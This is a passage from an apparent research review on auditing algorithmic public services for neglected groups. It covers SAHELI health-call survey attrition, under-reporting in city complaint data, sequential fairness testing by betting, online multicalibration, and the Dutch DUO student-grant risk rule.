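The birth-weight question may measure babies' weight rather than mothers' knowledge. Almost every mother in both groups said she knew her baby's weight. The survey scored "2.5" and "more than 2.5" as correct, and 2.5 kilograms is the usual cut-off for low birth weight. The called group's higher score could therefore mean that its babies were heavier, which would be a more valuable result than better knowledge.

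The three results also come from only two of the study's three cohorts. The published margins of error suggest that they are based on about 450 women who received a call and 500 who did not. In the third cohort, Dasgupta's team found no significant difference. They attribute this to women in that cohort listening more even without calls, which is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. The survey gives some reason to think that calls improve behaviour, but much weaker support for treating seconds of listening as a measure of benefit.

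### Who was not reached

The study began with 34,453 registered women and ended with interviews with fewer than one in twenty of them.

| Stage | Group offered calls | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 34,453 in both groups together | |
| Left after removing inactive women | 19,970 in both groups together | |
| Selected by the model | 4,495 | 4,495 (on paper only) |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | nobody called them |
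| Gave birth after the call date | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Took part in the survey | 701 | 850 |

The team removed 42% of the women as inactive before the model selected anyone, and this was the largest loss. A woman was eligible for a health worker's call only if she had answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks. This rule confirmed that her number still worked and saved health workers' time, but it also excluded women who had changed numbers, lost their phones or had to share one with relatives who did not pass on calls. Some of these women may have needed help most, but no priority score could have made them eligible for a call.

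The survey left out 1,026 women whom the model selected but who did not answer the health worker's call. It could not leave out similar women from the comparison group, because nobody had called that group to find out who would answer. The researchers matched the groups on the Whittle index, which estimates how much a call would help a woman, not how likely she is to answer. Some of the measured benefit could therefore reflect differences between women who answer calls and women who do not. However, the groups reported taking iron and calcium during pregnancy at nearly the same rates, which suggests that any such difference between them was not large.

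After removing duplicate and invalid numbers, interviewers called 3,024 women for the survey and completed 1,554 interviews, or 51%. (The stage-by-stage count above gives three fewer.) In 469 cases nobody answered. In the other cases without a completed interview, the mother was unavailable, her registration details were wrong or she had lost the pregnancy. A survey about care after birth has to exclude women who lost a pregnancy, so it cannot show whether the service failed them.

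### Auditing several outcomes

Supporters of statistical audits can accept this and reply that their methods do not depend on a single outcome. An auditor can run the same calibration check or group search on costs, illness and hospital admissions, then investigate any group that fares badly on one of them. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same for Black and white patients. Their conclusion is convincing partly because the medical test results agreed with the count of chronic conditions.

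Adding outcomes raises the threshold for statistical significance only slightly. In the earlier example of 9,920 possible groups, a finding needed a t-value of about 4.6 to pass a Bonferroni correction. Searching the same groups on four outcomes would raise that to about 4.8.

The main expense is collecting the data. A hospital already has test results on file, whereas ARMMAN had to interview mothers months after the calls. A new study would need about 810 interviews in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on calcium use as large as the one reported. Checking whether the effect holds within a particular group would require that many interviews in each arm from that group alone, which at the survey's completion rate means phoning more than 3,000 of its members. Women with little or no schooling made up 5.5% of those SAHELI called, so the published result probably includes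 only about 25 of them in each arm. An effect estimated from so few women could easily be off by 25 percentage points.

The additional outcomes must also not have the same gaps as the original one. A chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the hospital data had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. The count of conditions may therefore still understate their illness. Several outcomes that all depend on seeing a doctor could give consistent results and still miss the same people. Surveys don't depend on doctor visits, but their results depend on who answers.

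Even good measures of need can conflict. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* adjusted the Dutch formula for paying insurers to account for people's ratings of their own health. The strictest version overpaid insurers by an average of 548 euros a year for people whose records indicated illness, and underpaid them by 183 euros for everyone else. An auditor using recorded spending would object to both errors, but someone who thinks past spending understates what sick people need might accept the overpayment. The regulator therefore has to decide which outcome takes priority before an audit can identify the underpaid group.

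## Can an audit see people who never ask or have left?

Even an auditor with a good measure of need can apply it only to people who appear in the records. Someone who never phoned a city helpline, or who dropped out of a health programme last year, usually has no recent outcome to check. The people a service neglects most therefore tend to leave the fewest records, so both the model and the audit may miss them.

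### How need goes unrecorded

Selective labels are outcomes that are recorded only if someone made a particular decision earlier. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out. In medicine, the problem is called verification bias (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026), and it arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

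Leaving these people out can greatly distort an audit. Suppose a clinic tests 100 of its 1,000 patients and finds 40 with a disease. Its risk score had flagged 36 of them, so the false-negative rate appears to be 10%. If another 60 patients have the disease but never got the test, and the score flagged none of them, the true rate is 64%.

Under-reporting is the gap between the problems people have and those they report. It depends on the people affected, whereas selective labels depend on the operator's decisions. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) point out in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish an unreported flood from no flood. A city that acts only on reports will systematically neglect the neighbourhoods that report less.

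City complaint lines such as New York's 311 have both problems, because the city records how serious a fault was only if a resident reports it and the city then inspects it.

### Using repeat reports to measure reporting

A neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may report few of them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to tell these cases apart using only the complaint log. The first report of a fallen tree proves that the tree is there. Any further reports of the same tree show how quickly people in that area report such problems.

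In their model, reports of an existing incident arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, following a Poisson process. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody knows when the incident began, so the count starts just after the first report and ends when the city inspects or repairs the fault, or after a fixed maximum period. With one rate for all incidents of a type, the estimate is

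λ = number of repeat reports / total time observed after the first reports

Suppose a city logs 100 fallen branches in each of two districts and inspects each branch ten days after the first report. That gives 1,000 days of observation per district. If 200 repeat reports come from the first district and 50 from the second, the reporting rates (λ) are 0.2 and 0.05 per branch per day, and the average waits for a first report are 5 and 20 days. The chance that nobody reports a branch that lies there for *T* days is e^(−λ*T*). For 20 days, this is 2% in the first district and 37% in the second, although both districts have the same number of branches on record.

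The researchers applied the model to requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They started with 223,416 requests and had 81,638 incidents left after removing uninspected requests and repeat calls by the same person. They also used 949,352 requests to Chicago's transport and water departments. They accounted for the type of incident and, in New York, for the tree's condition and the risk inspectors assigned to it.

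| Estimated average wait for a first report | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111 days | 221 days |

Some neighbourhoods reported comparable incidents three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, and population density did not explain these patterns. Reporting speed also varied widely between areas of Chicago, though some of the demographic patterns were different.

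Liu and colleagues tested the model on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York in August 2020, because they knew roughly when that damage occurred. When they sorted incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the bins' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing areas than at dating a particular incident.

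It also requires several people to come across the same problem and report it independently. This works for potholes and fallen trees, but not for bed bugs in a flat or a woman who has stopped receiving health messages. If nobody in an area reports anything, there are no repeat reports to count.

### Problems inside people's homes

Heating failures are harder to study because often only the residents know about them. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1.6 million heating and hot water complaints in New York. Its model uses a building's age, size and structure to predict whether it had a problem, and the neighbourhood's population to predict how likely each household was to call. If each household has a chance *a* of calling, the chance that at least one household in a building with *u* flats calls is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*u*. At *a*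 = 10%, this is 34% for four flats and 98.5% for forty.

The model flagged three large buildings on Staten Island, all reserved for elderly people. They had 265 flats and structural features associated with heating problems, but residents made only 12 calls in eight heating seasons. An auditor relying on complaints would overlook a group like this, although nobody has confirmed that the heating there had failed.

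The estimates depend on the assumption that building features predict faults, while neighbourhood features predict only whether residents report them. If landlords maintain similar buildings worse in some neighbourhoods, the extra faults could inflate the model's estimates of how readily residents there complain. Estimated reporting of heating faults was higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, whereas Liu's team found slower reporting of tree problems in such neighbourhoods. The two studies cover different problems, and Boxer and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other cities or other kinds of complaint.

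Inspections that nobody requested provide firmer evidence. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million inspection ratings, leaving out inspections that complaints had triggered. They then predicted future complaints and inspection ratings.

| Correlation with | Model trained on complaints only | Model trained on complaints and inspections |
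|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' ratings | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Complaints | 0.54 | 0.24 |

An auditor with only complaint data would have preferred the first model, which was much worse at predicting actual conditions. However, ratings were available for only five of the 139 types of incident.

### When a model learns from the complaints it escalates

A city that trains a model to sort complaints may also make the gaps in its records worse. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide which complaints to New York's Department of Buildings should go to an inspector at once. They warn of a feedback loop in which the model escalates few complaints from an area, inspectors therefore record few defects there, and a model retrained on those records may escalate even fewer. This resembles the retention model described earlier, except that residents need not leave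 for their data to disappear.

The study proposes three safeguards:

- Reward the model for escalating complaints from areas with few recent escalations.
- Regularly escalate a random sample of low-priority complaints to see what inspectors find.
- Compare results between demographic groups at set times, and retrain the model if the gap exceeds a limit.

The random sample is the most useful of the three for an audit, because it produces outcomes for cases chosen independently of the model's ranking. But all three start from complaints, so none would reach the buildings on Staten Island where no one complains.

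The team also proposes correcting for under-reporting, but its formula reverses the logic of Liu's method. It estimates an area's tendency to report as one minus the share of complaints that are repeats. If two areas each file 100 complaints, with 60 repeats in the first and 10 in the second, the formula gives reporting rates of 40% and 90% and estimates 250 and 111 true incidents. But many repeats are a sign that people report readily, so the correction would direct more help to the area where people already report more readily. Aldridge and colleagues list applying the correction to the department's data as a priority for future work, so the error may not have affected their results.

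The safeguards are still proposals, and the models are prototypes. The classifiers for sorting complaints failed on 2020 data that the team had held out of training. The team takes this as a reason not to deploy the classifiers without first testing them in live operation.

### Random checks of people the service did not reach

The most direct remedy is to pick unserved people at random and find out whether they need the service. Suppose a service has 20,000 people on file whom it has not served. It checks 1% of them, or 200 people, and finds 50 in need:

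estimate: 20,000 × 50/200 = 5,000 people

margin of error: 20,000 × 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 1,200 people

The service can therefore be 95% confident that between 3,800 and 6,200 unserved people need help. If it already serves 3,000 people in need, its false-negative rate is about 63% (range 56% to 67%), which it could not have calculated from data on the people it served alone.

Sampling only the unserved also takes fewer checks than sampling everyone. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an example in which a system passes over 70% of cases. If auditors check 300 of those cases and find none that the system should have selected, missed cases almost certainly make up less than 0.9% of the whole population. Sampling the whole population would take about 431 checks to support the same conclusion.

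The same 200 checks reveal very little about a small group. A group of 300 among the 20,000 would contribute three people on average, and about one sample in twenty would include none of them. If one of the three needed help, the 95% interval for the number in need across the group would run from about 3 to about 270. If half the group needed help, a sample of three would still include nobody in need one time in eight.

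To estimate the group's rate of need to within ten points, the service would have to check about 73 of its 300 members. It can do that for a named group whose members it can identify. If nobody has thought of the group, the service would have to check about a quarter of all 20,000 people at random to expect 73 members in the sample. Random checks therefore work well for measuring total unmet need but poorly for discovering small neglected groups.

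Nonresponse can widen the range much more than chance does. If only 100 of the 200 people respond and 25 of them need help, the number in need among all 200 could be anywhere from 25 to 125. In the full population, that is 2,500 to 12,500 people, before allowing for sampling error. Such a response rate is realistic, since SAHELI's survey completed interviews with 51% of the women called.

The operator also has to sample from a list that includes the people it is looking for. Its current records include people the service ranked too low, and old contact lists include many who have left. To find people who never enrolled, it needs a list from elsewhere, such as a register of addresses. But measuring people's need doesn't show whether the service would have helped them. To learn that, the operator has to offer the service to some people at random. A service floor already does this if it gives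 everyone a known chance of selection.

### Censuses, surveys and complaints

Linking service records to a census or register can reveal who is missing. *Don't look now* (Ricou and Epstein, 2026) examines how the United States divides money for replacing lead water pipes. The formula depends on the lead pipes that water systems report, and it treated 6,716 systems that filed no inventory, serving 4.5 million people, as free of lead. In Texas, the reported pipes covered only 55% of water connections. Such a comparison can reveal a gap, but somebody still has to inspect the unreported pipes to find out how many contain lead.

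An outreach survey can ask about need directly. In a 2021 survey, only about 40% of tenants who had lost heat had called 311, an official from New York's housing department said at a 2024 hearing (citymeetings.nyc, *How do 311 complaint rates compare to detailed surveys and tenant support*, 2024). If that share were the same in every group, 4,000 households that called would imply 10,000 without heat. But the share probably varies between groups, so one citywide multiplier would understate need among those least likely to call. The official cautioned that inspectors might not have confirmed every outage.

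Complaints are still useful for finding severe, recurring problems among people who speak up. The New York City Comptroller identified 1,077 buildings where tenants complained about a lack of heat more than five times in every heating season from 2017 to 2021.

| Source | What it adds | Whom it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Location and type of recurring problems | People who do not complain |
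| Linked census or register | People or places absent from service records | People absent from the register, and need that it does not record |
| Outreach survey | Need among people who never asked | People who do not answer |
| Random checks | An estimate of total unmet need | Small groups, and people outside the list sampled |

### Cost, privacy and delay

Boxer's team thinks it would cost too much to rely on surveys, sensors and inspections of a large random sample of buildings. For a citywide total, the sample can be fairly small. Ricou and Epstein calculate that auditing 63,510 pipes across the country would be enough to correct the lead funding formula and would cost 1.23% of one year's funds. Cities can also use the routine inspections they already make, as Balachandar and colleagues did. Cost is a bigger problem for small groups, because an auditor may have to visit a large share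 of the members. Random visits also take inspectors' time away from known complaints.

Some operators may prefer not to look. Ricou and Epstein estimate that under the lead formula, Indiana loses about $75 a year in funding for each uncertain pipe it investigates. The formula counts uncertain pipes as lead at the same rate as the state's documented pipes, but the ones Indiana investigates turn out to be lead less often. To remove this incentive, the researchers propose that a federal agency, not the states, draw the random sample.

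Privacy matters more when people have a reason to stay silent. City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of ‘No Heat’ Complaints* (2026) reports that many New York tenants complain anonymously for fear of retaliation, because complaints are public and landlords get an automated call about each one. An unexpected visit could also expose them. Auditors can reduce the risk by asking for consent, keeping names from landlords and publishing only totals. Liu's team needed only scrambled identifiers to filter out repeat calls by the same person. But linking records or visiting homes requires more identifying information than counting repeat reports does, and some people will reasonably refuse.

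Survey results can also arrive too late for a service that retrains its model every few weeks. At the hearing in March 2024, the housing official could give results only from the 2021 survey, because the department had not yet analysed the 2023 answers on this question. A service can avoid much of this delay by checking a few randomly chosen people every week and using repeat reports, where they exist, to decide where to check more often. At 50 checks a week, it would complete the 200 needed for the citywide estimate in a month, but it would need about two years to make 73 checks in a group of 300.

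## Can neglect be detected while the system keeps changing?

A service that needs two years to check 73 members of a small group will have retrained its model many times before it gets an answer. Yearly audits have a similar problem even with large groups. Suppose that for nine months a phone line reaches 80% of the evening workers who need a call, then retrains its model and reaches 40% for the next three. The yearly figure is 70%, which describes neither model, and the service may be using a third model by the time the auditor publishes it. Outside events can also change a model's behaviour quickly. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, cite a hospital model for detecting sepsis that raised 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic and was then temporarily switched off.

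Auditors can check more often, but this raises the risk of false alarms because an ordinary significance test assumes that the sample size is fixed in advance and the data are tested once. If an auditor tests each week's data separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Pooling all the data so far and retesting every week lowers this to about a third, but the chance keeps rising over time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

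Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, found false alarm rates above 50% in some cases when they repeated an ordinary test without correction. They also tried halving the significance level at every check, which keeps the total false alarm rate below 5%. But the level falls to 0.005% by the tenth check, so problems that begin late are very hard to detect.

### Betting against the standard

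Testing by betting replaces the p-value with an auditor's running balance. The auditor starts with one unit and, before seeing each result, bets that the service will fail. The odds must give the auditor no expected gain if the service meets its standard.

Suppose the standard is that the service reaches at least 80% of a group's members in need, and the auditor suspects that it reaches only 60%. Each time the auditor checks a randomly chosen member in need, the stake changes by the ratio of the two probabilities:

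service fails: 40% / 20% = 2, so the stake doubles

service succeeds: 60% / 80% = 0.75, so the stake loses a quarter

If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor expects to break even. If it is higher, the auditor expects to lose. Six failures in ten cases give a combined multiplier of 2⁶ × 0.75⁴ = 20.25.

An auditor whose stake reaches 20 times its starting value can reject the standard at the 5% level, whenever they stop. The odds are set so that, if the service meets the standard, an auditor who starts with one unit can't expect to finish with more. The stake therefore has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, because otherwise the auditor could plan to stop there and expect a gain. Statisticians call a running stake with this property an e-process. Being free to stop at any time means the auditor needs more evidence to reject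 the standard than in a single planned test, where five failures in ten cases would be enough.

The speed of detection depends on the bet. If the true rate is 60%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 29 cases. If the true rate is 70%, the same bet is too large and takes about 450 cases, while a bet designed for 70% would take about 106. Even with the right bet, then, halving the shortfall requires almost four times as many cases. This fits what *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found, that the evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the tolerance.

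An auditor can monitor several groups by dividing the starting unit among bets on each of them. With 20 groups, each bet starts at 0.05 and has to grow 400-fold to reach 20 by itself. At a true rate of 60%, that takes about 57 cases from the neglected group, compared with 29 if its bet starts with the whole unit.

Chugg and colleagues bet on the difference between two named groups instead of a fixed standard. After checking one person from each group, the auditor multiplies the stake by

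1 + λ × (result for group A − result for group B)

where a result is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if not. The auditor sets λ from earlier results only. If the service selects 60% of people in need in group A and 40% in group B, the best λ is about 0.38 and the stake reaches 20 after about 76 pairs. The method can also use data collected for another purpose, such as records in which some districts are over-represented, if the auditor knows each person's chance of appearing in the data and gives more weight to the less likely ones. That chance must never be zero, so a service floor would help the auditor as well as the users.

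### When the gap opens later

A fixed bet loses money while the service is doing well. If the phone line meets the 80% standard for its first 200 cases, the stake typically shrinks to about a hundred-millionth of a unit. If the rate then falls to 60%, the auditor needs about 200 more cases to recover the losses and reach 20. Dividing the starting unit among 400 bets that begin at different points avoids this. The bet that begins when the service gets worse starts with only 1/400 of a unit, but it reaches 20 after about 86 cases.

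The cumulative-sum chart, a much older tool from industrial quality control, solves the same problem by never letting the stake fall below one unit. The auditor can then no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but the threshold sets a minimum for the average time until one occurs. With ten cases a week and a threshold of 5,200, false alarms come at least ten years apart on average, and a fall from 80% to 60% takes about eight weeks to detect.

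Chugg and colleagues prove that their method eventually detects any gap that opens and stays above some minimum size. In a test, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the method detected the change while keeping its false alarm rate. The method offers no guarantee if the gap opens and then closes. A service that retrains every month could neglect a group in some months and favour it in others, and the gains and losses on the bet might cancel.

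An auditor may not know what kind of change to expect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps revising an estimate of what has changed in a stream of text or images, and compares each new item with a set of older ones. In the experiments, as few as 30 older items were enough to control false alarms. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes up doctors' consultations, the method detected changes faster than monitors that used a fixed measure. However, it detects change rather than neglect, and if the service was already failing a group when the older items were collected, that failure is part of the baseline.

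### Letting the auditor choose the next group

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues let the auditor choose a different group before every case, based on all the results so far, and carry the stake over from one group to the next. This is valid because the hypothesis is that the service meets its standard for every group above a minimum size. If that is true, the auditor cannot expect to make money, whatever sequence of groups they choose. As in sample splitting, earlier cases help to find a group and later ones test it, but the auditor can switch groups at any time.

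The framework sets two hypotheses against each other. The model's hypothesis is that no group containing at least, say, 5% of users falls below the standard. The auditor's hypothesis is that this particular way of choosing groups will settle on failing ones within an agreed number of cases. The audit goes like this:

1. Choose a group, draw a case from it at random and find out whether the system succeeded.
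2. Update the stake against the model's hypothesis. If it reaches 20, conclude that a failing group exists.
3. Once the agreed number of cases is complete, start a second stake that grows with each success. If it reaches 20, conclude that the system has passed this audit.

Passing therefore shows only that this auditor's method did not find a failing group. For example, an auditor who checks only groups defined by age and sex could pass a phone line that neglects evening workers. The two hypotheses become opposites only if the auditor's method is certain to find a failing group eventually if one exists, and only as the agreed number of cases grows without limit. In the team's simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand often passed systems that had real failures.

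Those simulations used 448 science questions and a system made to do badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the hypothesis that the system met the standard of 85% correct after 15 to 25 questions, which is the basis for the claim that 20 observations can be enough. Auditors who had to find the weakness themselves generally needed more. The second test used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without being told what the categories were.

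The results are promising for services where each check is expensive, but 20 cases will seldom be enough to detect neglect of a group that nobody has thought of. Cases must also be drawn at random within each group, so an auditor can't bet on complaints already known to be justified. A winning stake shows that some group is being neglected, but not which one, since the auditor may have bet on several.

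The framework also assumes that the system stays fixed during the audit. If the service retrains, a stake of 20 is still good evidence that some version failed some group, because the bets remain fair as long as every version meets the standard. A pass is less reliable, because it isn't evidence that the next version will meet the standard.

### Cumulative sums for groups nobody listed

A cumulative sum can also run over people instead of weeks. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) use one part of the data to train several models that predict a forecast's errors from people's attributes. They sort the remaining people from largest to smallest predicted error and keep a running total of the actual errors beyond a set tolerance, giving more weight to people with larger predicted errors. If the forecast is wrong for some group, the total climbs across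 that group and then levels off or falls. The height of the peak is the test statistic, and its position indicates the group's size. Simulated outcomes show how high the peak could get by chance.

The team tried this on a model that predicts whether patients of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital will die within a year. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it with samples of 4,000 to 8,000. The test's detection rate reached 100%, far above the alternatives. Further analysis showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. Few auditors would have listed that group beforehand, because it depends on the model's score.

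Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied the test to leading models for detecting skin cancer in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*. They found that the models often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. One of the two datasets recorded skin tone, but it had too few patients with darker skin to include them in the evaluation.

Feng and colleagues' test is a single check, so repeating it every month brings back the problem of false alarms. An auditor could instead use the test to find a group, write down the rule that defines the group, and then bet on how the service treats new people who fit the rule.

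### Correcting forecasts as they are made

Online multicalibration builds the checking into the model. The model forecasts each person's outcome, then adjusts once the outcome is known and before the next person arrives. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm whose guarantee holds even if an adversary picks every person and outcome, so the guarantee also holds when the population drifts or a new treatment changes the risks.

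If such an adversary could predict each forecast, it could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 points. The algorithm therefore draws its forecast at random, for example from 49% and 51%. The adversary may know the odds of each forecast but not which one will be drawn. The algorithm keeps a running total of past errors for every group and score band, and it chooses the odds so that a combined measure of these errors is expected to grow very little, whatever the outcome.

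The guarantee for each group and score band is

| average outcome − average forecast | ≤ α × (all forecasts made / forecasts for that group in that band)

where α shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts. This is a promise about the whole record. If forecasts for a group were ten points too high in spring and ten points too low in autumn, the errors can cancel. The next forecast may also be wrong.

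The guarantee is weak for a group that has left. Suppose the group accounts for 1,000 of the first 10,000 forecasts, all in one band, and α is 0.02. The average forecast for the group may then be wrong by up to 20 points. If the group leaves and the service reaches a total of 40,000 forecasts, α falls to 0.01, but the group's share falls from 10% to 2.5%, so the permitted error rises to 40 points. The algorithm does nothing to bring the group back. Selective labels are also a problem, because the algorithm can correct its forecasts only with recorded outcomes.

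*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that in the worst case the total error of such algorithms must grow at least as fast as about *T*^(2/3) over *T* forecasts, a rate that existing algorithms match. The average error after a million forecasts is then about 0.01, as with a fixed dataset. Real services may change less than the worst case assumes, and *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose error is smaller when they do. For calibration without groups, if the outcome rate is stable within each of *J* periods, its total error grows with √(*JT*), so the average error is about 0.0035 with 12 periods and a million forecasts. With groups, the improvement also depends on how well simple scores built from the groups can predict the outcomes.

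### Forecasts that change what they predict

A service acts on its forecasts, so the forecasts can affect the outcomes that auditors later check them against. Suppose a health line calls only women it gives at least a 50% chance of staying enrolled. In one group, 20% stay without calls and 70% stay with them. If the health line forecasts 20% for this group, it makes no calls and 20% stay. If it forecasts 70%, it calls the women and 70% stay. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration audit would pass the service whether it neglected the group or helped it.

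Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses online algorithms like the ones above to prove that multicalibrated forecasts are always attainable when forecasts influence outcomes. But Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when they are multicalibrated for every possible group, and can be the least accurate ones available. Perdomo assumes that forecasts change people's outcomes but not who arrives, so the proof doesn't cover a group that shrinks because its members leave.

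A forecast can also become wrong because the service acts on it. If a service calls women with a 50% risk of dropping out and the calls lower that risk to 20%, the original forecast will look far too high. A model retrained on these records without data on who was called would give the women lower risk scores, the calls would stop, and their risk would return to 50%. SAHELI reduces this danger by estimating risk separately with and without a call, but only if the service keeps collecting data on both women who are called and women who are not.

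### Moving neglect to another group

When the number of places is fixed, a correction that brings some people in must push others out. In this invented example, a service makes 500 calls among 1,000 women in need, then raises the scores of evening workers.

| Group | In need | Called before | Called after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening workers | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Young rural women | 100 | 50 | 25 |
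| Everyone else | 800 | 430 | 425 |

The overall rate stays at 50%, and an auditor who watches only evening workers would report a success, even though the false-negative rate among young rural women has risen from 50% to 75%. If the extra calls had instead replaced calls to women who did not need them, no one in need would have lost out. An operator can tell which has happened only by checking who lost their places and searching all groups again after each correction.

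### Groups followed through several updates

Davis and colleagues provide rare evidence of how repeated updates affect groups. They used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one set of models unchanged and recalibrated each model in the other set whenever its calibration for the whole population got worse. This happened twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

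Gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men changed over time in both sets. Updates affected overall performance more than the gaps. When a gap had been stable, an update could widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged. When a gap was already changing, some updates restored the earlier balance and others made the gap worse. So an operator can't assume that an update which improves the average will help a group that is falling behind.

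The study provides only limited evidence about neglect. It compared two sexes but only two racial groups, because the other racial groups were too small. The updates adjusted the models' scores without rebuilding the models. The predictions came from past records and never influenced anyone's care, so the feedback loops described above could not occur.

Very few studies follow groups through several updates. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* listed testing for changes in fairness and updating models fairly as unsolved problems, and in 2025 Davis and colleagues still described the evidence as limited. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated hundreds of rounds of retraining, but with artificial users. No published study appears to follow groups through repeated retraining in a live service where the model decides who gets help.

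## Do discovered groups match the people who were harmed? Evidence from welfare

Tests with planted errors cannot show how group searches perform on real harm. In a few welfare cases, journalists, auditors or courts have shown that a system treated some people worse than others. Researchers can compare the group a search returns with the people the system harmed, although most of these cases involve excess scrutiny rather than neglect.

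### The Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a scoring rule to help decide whose address to check, and it scored more than 350,000 students. Holstege and colleagues published the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + a small adjustment)

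The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who lived nearer their parents got more points. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For example, two 21-year-olds living between 5 and 10 kilometres from their parents would each start with 55 points. With no adjustment, the one in basic vocational education would score 66, which is high risk, and the one at university would score 44, which is average. Staff used the risk categories to choose students for investigation.

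The rule did not use ethnicity or nationality, and its effect on students from migrant families went unnoticed for over ten years. In June 2023, the broadcaster NOS, the Higher Education Press Agency and the investigative platform Investico reported that nearly all the students represented by lawyers in disputes over these checks had a migration background.

DUO held no data on students' origins, so it asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for counts. The office counted grant recipients by country of birth and origin for five years between 2014 and 2022. To protect privacy, it rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld any below ten. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used these counts for the first audit.

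The totals showed how a rule that ignored origin could still discriminate. Being in vocational education and living less than 10 kilometres from one's parents both raised a student's score. Students with either characteristic were more likely to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Age partly had the opposite effect, because students over 22 were also more likely to have such a background but got fewer points than younger students.

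In 2024, the Dutch education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

### The re-audit by clustering

Holstege's team, mostly from Algorithm Audit, then tested whether a search without data on origin would have found the same students. They used bias-aware clustering, which forms groups of people with similar features by repeatedly splitting the group whose results vary most. The main test started with the 2014 records of 248,649 students. The team removed 34,050 whom the rule had not scored, for example because their distance was missing, leaving 214,599.

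| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 26.3% | 57.4% | 16.3% |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical education | University only | Higher professional | Vocational |
| Typical distance from parents | Far | Slightly more often 20 to 50 km | Near |

The team estimated the share with a non-European background afterwards from the national totals. They kept a fifth of the records out of the clustering to test the result. In these records, the rule rated 49% of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. Data from 2019, when far fewer university students received the grant, gave two clusters with a similar pattern. In one, the rule rated 46% as high risk, and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, these figures were 17% and 14%.

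Cluster 3, which the rule treated worst, therefore had the largest share of students from the group that suffered discrimination. But the published shares imply that only about 14,400 of the roughly 41,000 students with a non-European background in the 2014 analysis, or 35%, were in this cluster. It also contained about 20,700 students without such a background. A government that compensated only the students in cluster 3 would have left out almost two thirds of those with a non-European background.

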